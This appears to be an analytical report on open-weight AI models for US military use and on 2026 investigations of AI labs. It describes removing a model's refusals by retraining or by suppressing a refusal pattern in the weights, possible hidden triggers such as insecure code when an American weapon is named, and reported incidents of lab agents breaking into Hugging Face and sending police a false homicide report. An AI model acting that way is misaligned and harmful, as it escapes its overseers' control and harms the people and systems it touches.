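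OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019. The startup EdgeRunner AI retrained the smaller one on military documents, for use on devices without an internet connection. According to Forlini, by October 2026 gpt-oss ranked 19th in use among open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenAI's agreements with the Pentagon since then have been for its closed models.

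### What changes when the military holds the weights

Claude already ran on isolated military computers, where Anthropic could neither watch nor change it. But Anthropic still owned the model, licensed it on conditions, and was the only company that could retrain it. The weights of an open model give the military several powers that it did not have over Claude:

1. **Running it anywhere.** The military can copy the model onto a ship or a laptop and use it without a connection. It needs no permission for each new location.
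2. **Freezing a version.** A frozen model stays as it was when testers examined it, so they don't have to repeat their work after each update.
3. **Retraining it.** Engineers can train the model further on classified documents. Under Palantir's arrangement, agencies own the new weights that result, as Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported.
4. **Removing refusals.** The military can train the model on examples in which it answers requests it used to decline. It can also edit the weights directly. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern that accompanied refusals. When they suppressed the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing.
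5. **Keeping it.** The maker cannot withdraw the model during a dispute.

The ability to modify an open-weight model would let the Pentagon settle the argument over "minimal refusal rates" without negotiating. If an analyst's model refused to rank enemy fuel depots, the Pentagon could change the model instead of asking OpenAI to.

Open-weight models still differ in their license terms. Beam uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that is permanent and sets no limits on what users do with the software. Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before Beam's weights came out. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that companies with revenue above $20 million must reach a separate deal with Meta before offering Muse Spark Open as a hosted service. A large integrator might therefore have to negotiate with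 Meta before hosting the model for the military.

### What it costs to run one's own model

The weights are free, but the military has to provide the computers. At one byte per parameter, Beam takes up about 500 gigabytes. Each token uses only a small part of the model, but different tokens use different parts, so the whole model has to be in memory. A server would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for users' documents. Reflection also offers compressed versions with somewhat lower quality. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes 15 gigabytes, so a unit in the field will usually need to use a much smaller model than an office near a data center.

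Cheaper models don't always save money. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* describes a study of 6,800 tasks by researchers at several American universities and Microsoft. Cheaper models ended up costing more than expensive ones on a third of the tasks, because they took longer and sometimes failed. Scale's claim of a 99% saving is for one narrow job that it trained a model to do.

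The Pentagon would also have to take over work that a lab normally does. The Apache license has no warranty, so no one has to fix a fault unless the military pays someone to. To use a better version of the base model, engineers have to repeat the retraining and the tests. An adversary can download the same base model and practice attacks on it in private, and some of these would probably work on the military's version too. Once the military has trained the model on classified data, it must protect the new weights as it protects the data.

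### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model's score had been rising by about 14 points a year as of September, so a four-month gap was a little under 5 points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher, at 167, in September 2026.

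The gap is larger for the Pentagon because the leading open models are Chinese. Reflection says Beam scored about the same in the company's own tests as GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in July, three months before Beam. Adding those three months to Epoch's four gives a rough estimate for an American open model:

| Model | Months behind the best closed model | Points on Epoch's index |
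|---|---|---|
| Best open model from any country | 4 | About 5 |
| Beam at its launch | 7 | About 8 |
| Beam after the military has frozen it for a year | 19 | About 22 |

The estimate for Beam is probably too favorable. It assumes that GLM-5.2 was as good as any open model in July and that a company's tests of its own product are reliable. Marshall notes that, even by the companies' own published scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line.

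An 8-point gap may not matter much for summarizing a supply report. It matters more in cyber operations, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that another misses. The Pentagon wants models that are both capable and easy to test, but the last row of the table shows that these goals conflict. Freezing a model makes it easier to test, but freezing it for a year sacrifices more capability than choosing an open model did.

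The closed models on government networks may not always be the newest. If the Pentagon approved an open model faster than a closed one, soldiers could find the open one just as good.

### Chinese models

The four open models that developers used most on OpenRouter in October came from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi. Nvidia's Nemotron was fifth.

In December 2025 Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the Pentagon was banning DeepSeek and other foreign AI models for personnel and contractors, according to TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025). That interview summary is not very reliable, since it also wrongly places Gemini's launch on classified networks. But the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law the same month, also orders the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

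Running a Chinese model on an isolated network would prevent it from sending data to China, but the model could still have hidden behavior that tests might miss, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions an American weapon. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department evaluate Chinese frontier models along with others.

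An American product built on a Chinese model is harder to keep out, because the product's name may not reveal the model's origin. The Pentagon's September 2026 software rules help a little by requiring teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Even Nvidia's models are not purely American. The company is developing a base model for future versions of Nemotron with Mistral, a French company, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. This is unlikely to trouble the Pentagon much, since France is an ally.

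### Who gains from open models

Open models weaken the labs' bargaining position even if the military seldom uses them. When Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" clause, the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks. With Beam or Nemotron already approved, it could switch at once to a somewhat worse model and keep it indefinitely. The threat to switch also limits what a lab can charge for routine work.

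The makers of open models are unlikely to become prime contractors in the labs' place. Nvidia makes its money selling chips to nearly everyone. Reflection may eventually earn something from support and hosting, but any competitor can offer the same services for Beam without paying Reflection for the weights.

Integrators gain the most from open-weight models. When Palantir supplied Claude to the military, Anthropic trained the model and set terms for its use. With Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron, Palantir takes over much of that role. According to ExecutiveBiz, Palantir's system records how people use the model and trains it further on those records. Palantir also supplies the security controls and the software that connects the model to an agency's data. If the model gives bad advice, the agency will complain to Palantir, since Nvidia only published the model's weights.

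The agency owns the retrained weights and could take them to another company, but it would also have to replace the software around them, which is probably harder than replacing the model. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) is more optimistic about competition, arguing that open models let small defense startups and the Air Force's own programmers build tools without spending billions of dollars on training. That could limit Palantir's power, but it would still benefit companies and military units that build systems rather than labs that train models.

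The labs keep an advantage wherever the military needs the best model available. Michael himself gave a reason to keep buying from them in September, when he worried about what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". With a 5-point gap, the labs still have a real military market, but their customer can leave more easily than Lockheed's can.

### Safety without the developer

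Critics of military AI may object to open weights because the military can remove every safeguard the developer put in. OpenAI says it can block requests on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Anthropic could at least withhold the next version of Claude Gov. The only safeguard that comes with Beam's weights is the model's refusals, which users can remove. In July, the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its AI contracts. With Beam, there may be no contract that limits use, and the Apache license contains no guardrails.

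Scale gives the example of an analyst on an air-gapped network who asks for a summary of public reports about a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model should answer the first request and decline the second, and there is no outside filter to catch a mistake. Scale says further training lowered a small Nemotron model's risk score on Scale's test of national security dangers from 25.8 to 15.3. The same kind of training can raise the score again, and engineers may do this by accident while teaching the model something else. Reflection therefore released Beam with tools that measure how changes affect its safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). The military could also install its own filter.

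Defenders of open weights reply that the user, not the developer, should be responsible. An officer who orders an unlawful strike is accountable under military law, whatever software was used to plan it, while a company's employees are not. Holding the weights also lets the Pentagon test a model more thoroughly, because its testers can run as many trials as they like, examine the model's internal activity, and keep their methods secret from the developer.

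The argument about responsibility is strong for a strike, where an officer gives an order and investigators can later ask who gave it. It is weaker for surveillance, because people may never learn that a model combined their records. Defenders of open weights also promise too much about testing. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) notes that the military already relies on open-source software such as Linux. Engineers can read Linux's source code line by line, but a model's weights are numbers that nobody fully understands. Access to the weights also helps little without enough testers, and cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office left it with fewer.

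Publishing a model's weights also gives them to everyone else. In June 2026 Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation, as reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with his interest in open models, because an adversary can download Beam as easily as the Pentagon can. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by buying a private copy of a closed model's weights, with the right to retrain it. The lab would lose most of its control over how the military used the model, but it would be selling something that neither a rival nor an adversary could download for free.

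## Investigations of AI labs and the protection of defense work

A lab might hope that supplying the Pentagon earns it lenient treatment from the rest of the government, even if the military could replace it. Officials who rely on the lab's models would have a reason to oppose an investigation that might disrupt their use, and the lab could argue that strict rules would weaken national defense. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and a group of states all took action against labs, including OpenAI, which had a Pentagon agreement at the time.

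### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that the agency had opened an investigation earlier in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR, a research group, to examine safety incidents. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), a senior FTC official told Reuters that the probe covers the whole industry, and Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action over rogue AI agents.

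The probe followed several incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The same month, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Anthropic's agents also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that this seemed to confirm that the government was singling Anthropic out. But an FTC spokesperson told her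 that people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, had received such demands too. As of November 4, the FTC had not taken formal action against either lab or set a date for the testimony.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, a lab can hardly defend itself by blaming a rogue model. Ferguson also helps lead a White House AI task force, which has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Engadget describes the task force as more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it, so Ferguson has a role in both.

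The FTC Act has no exemption for military suppliers. But the agency protects consumers, and consumers don't use models on classified networks. The FTC's investigation therefore mainly threatens the labs' civilian business, which brings in nearly all their revenue.

### The Senate inquiry and the states

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records by October 1. He called it "reckless" for OpenAI to continue the tests after seeing its agents misbehave.

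Hawley relied on an assessment by METR, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI and did not establish when the company learned what the agents were doing. Hawley complained that they could not query the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models.

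OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). He did not cite OpenAI's military work as a reason to limit the inquiry. House members had already asked for internal logs by August 24 and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The article dismissed Hawley's inquiry as a mild concession to public opposition. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Congress's failure to pass AI rules supports the article's skepticism.

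It is unclear how fully OpenAI answered Hawley, whose chairmanship will soon end. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the committees and their subpoena power from January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The new majorities could continue the inquiry, expand it or drop it.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that state laws largely have companies write their own safety plans and then follow them. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October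 did so under older consumer-protection laws, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including all four frontier labs, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Signing it did not spare the labs the FTC investigation, which became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

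Anthropic signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude the company. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreements for the military's classified networks and signed the same accord, so supplying the Pentagon did not get a lab easier terms.

Some labs now ask for binding rules. OpenAI called for "mandatory national AI safety requirements" in September, and on November 30 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic separately renewed their calls for tighter guardrails, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). These appeals weaken the claim that the labs use military work only to avoid oversight, although a company can want regulation in general and still resist a particular rule.

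### How defense work could protect a lab

Defense work could most obviously protect a lab from investigation by making the Pentagon depend on it. The Intercept reported that the prototypes from the 2025 agreements became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. But the Pentagon needs frontier models more than it needs any particular lab. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). A law that stopped all the labs from training new models would therefore alarm the military much more than an investigation of one lab.

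Military use can also be a reason for more scrutiny. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept obtain the contracts, pointed out that the technology that hacked websites now informs Pentagon decisions. She argued that the public deserves to know the constraints on it.

Personal connections might help a lab too. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. It also hired Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon policy official, and Katrina Mulligan, who had worked for the secretary of the Army. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI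 three days later, but negotiations must have started before the ceremony, so the timing is not evidence that the commissions won the contract.

Such connections have corrupted military purchasing before. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating a deal to lease its tanker aircraft. She went to prison in 2005 after admitting she had favored the company. No comparable evidence exists against the labs' recruits. They can still help a company legally, because they know which officials make decisions and what will worry them.

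The value of political connections depends on who is in power. Anthropic recruited Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on national security and AI policy under President Biden, but under Trump these hires may have hurt the company more than they helped it. In a hostile opinion column titled *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) cites them as part of a campaign to rig the rules in Anthropic's favor.

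Lobbyists also cite national security, even for labs without a defense contract. In March 2025, before its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of state rules that could slow them in the race with China. It made a similar argument for letting labs train on copyrighted work. The argument has had mixed success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Anthropic cites national security to argue for stricter rules, including limits on selling advanced chips to China.

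### What the law exempts

Military exemptions usually cover particular uses of AI, not the companies that make it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A version of ChatGPT that only soldiers use could qualify, while the version sold to the public in France remains subject to the Act.

California's law has narrower gaps. It makes an exception for the federal government's lawful activity and lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect national security. The developer has to describe and justify the redactions as far as national security allows, and keep the original for five years. A lab with classified work would have more opportunities to redact, but it couldn't do so to hide an ordinary failure of its consumer product.

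Defense work can also protect a company from lawsuits. The government-contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, the copilot of a Marine helicopter, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court protected manufacturers whose designs the government had approved, reasoning that juries would otherwise second-guess the military's choices and manufacturers would charge the government more to cover the risk.

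The Court also gave an example that is unfavorable to the labs. If an official orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer gets no protection. A Pentagon office that buys a standard chatbot is in much the same position as that official.

A lab would have a better defense if the Pentagon specified the behavior that later caused harm. Suppose a contract listed the kinds of targeting requests that a model must answer, and the lab trained the model accordingly and warned officials about the errors it knew of. If someone sued because the model had answered one of those requests, the lab could say that the military chose the design. To get this protection, the lab would have to give up control, which would make it more like a traditional prime. It still could not use this defense against the eight states,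 whose suit concerns the public ChatGPT.

The government can also stop a case by claiming that it would expose state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit on those grounds against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where they were tortured. The court did not decide whether the accusation was true. A lab sued over a classified operation might have its case dismissed in the same way, but only the government can make the claim, and it could decline to do so for a lab it disliked.

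Government indemnity may become another benefit of defense work. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, and it has used this power for nuclear risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. No lab appears to have announced a Pentagon indemnity, but one that covered more than military work would be a large subsidy.

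### Boeing and the debarment of large contractors

The government can suspend a company from new federal contracts during an investigation, or debar it, usually for up to three years. Under the purchasing rules, officials may do this to protect the government but not to punish the company, and an agency can make exceptions for compelling reasons.

The government rarely suspends large contractors. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined 43 of the largest in a 2002 report. Since 1990, these companies had paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and other penalties, but the government had suspended only one of them, for five days. The figures are old, and a settlement does not always mean that a company did something wrong.

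Boeing received a much longer suspension the following year. The Air Force found that Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents during a competition to launch military satellites. It suspended three Boeing units in July 2003 and took away launches worth about $1 billion. The suspension lasted 20 months, a severe penalty for the launch business, but the rest of Boeing continued to win contracts. Lockheed was the only other company that could launch the largest satellites, so the Air Force had a reason to let Boeing return.

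The government treated Boeing more leniently after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud aviation regulators. A conviction could have led to a debarment review. Prosecutors agreed to postpone the case in return for $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, then revived it after deciding that Boeing had broken the agreement. In March 2025, with the charge still pending, Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. Prosecutors agreed two months later to drop the case, and a judge dismissed it in November.

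Prosecutors did not attribute their decision to Boeing's defense work. Boeing is also one of the country's largest exporters and one of only two big makers of airliners, and that alone might have protected it. Its size did not prevent the investigation or the fines. If defense work helped Boeing, it probably did so when officials were choosing a penalty.

### What four labs can show

| Lab | Pentagon supplier in 2026 | Main scrutiny in 2026 |
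|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | FTC subpoena, Senate inquiry, suit by eight states |
| Anthropic | Until the Pentagon phased it out | FTC subpoena and demand for testimony, Commerce Department order, supply-chain-risk designation |
| Google | Yes | Call by House Democrats for an antitrust and child-privacy investigation |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Senators' questions about its Pentagon work, foreign investigations of sexual images |

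OpenAI's experience shows that military suppliers are not immune from investigation. It accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, and by October the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and eight states were investigating it.

A weaker claim, that investigators would have treated OpenAI more harshly without its defense work, is much harder to test. All four labs signed with the Pentagon in 2025, which leaves no similar company without military ties for comparison. The pattern of FTC subpoenas also has a simpler explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other companies' systems, and the FTC asked them about such incidents. Google and xAI may have received demands that the agency has not confirmed.

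Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic comes closest to a test of whether defense work protects a lab, because OpenAI supplied the Pentagon while Anthropic opposed it. The FTC sent both companies similar subpoenas. In June, however, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a binding order, while OpenAI received only a request to limit a new model. With only two companies to compare, it is impossible to tell how much of that difference was due to defense work, the administration's dislike of Anthropic, or the fact that Anthropic had already released its model to the public.

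None of the investigations has produced a penalty yet. Boeing's record suggests that any protection would be easiest to see in the penalties. If the FTC found similar faults at both labs but gave only OpenAI a cheap settlement, the evidence that defense work protects a lab would be much stronger, though Anthropic's politics could also explain the difference.

### How defense ties expose a lab

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the company supplied the military. Otherwise, it would have had no usage clause to negotiate there, and officials would have had little reason to designate it. The order that followed also threatened its civilian customers. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over a contract term, unlike Boeing's units, which lost their eligibility over stolen documents.

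After Elon Musk quarreled with Trump in June 2025, Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and officials reviewed SpaceX's. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the officials had concluded most of these contracts were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Trump could threaten SpaceX's government work, but the agencies' dependence on it made the threat hard to carry out.

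A company can also attract opponents by working for the government. In November, 27 House Democrats questioned 12 technology contractors, including Palantir and Anduril, about how the Department of Homeland Security uses their products for surveillance. Delia Ramirez, who led the group, is seeking to chair the subcommittee that oversees the department. If the new majority takes a similar interest in military AI, the labs with the closest Pentagon ties will face the most questions.

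A president's help can have the same effect. The chipmaker Nvidia, which has its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump pressed its board. Lawmakers were already asking how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. Hendrix and Jackson record that some Republicans objected to the reinstatement and that Democratic leaders promised a wide investigation. No public evidence connects Trump's support to Nvidia's military work, and the company matters to Washington for many other reasons.

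Anthropic describes its political risks at length in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company says its views on safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, or visa trouble for its staff. It also warns that regulators could examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, but several of the events Anthropic lists had already happened.

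SpaceX gives investors the more ordinary warning that it could lose government business if its relations with agencies worsen. Anthropic's warning is broader, as Mint notes, because the company fears that the government's opinion of it will also influence commercial customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that some of these customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

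Anthropic does not promise investors that it will avoid such disputes. It says that it has supported political groups and expects to continue. Shareholders who would prefer a quieter company will have little power to insist on one, because under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust without a financial stake can choose a majority of the board.
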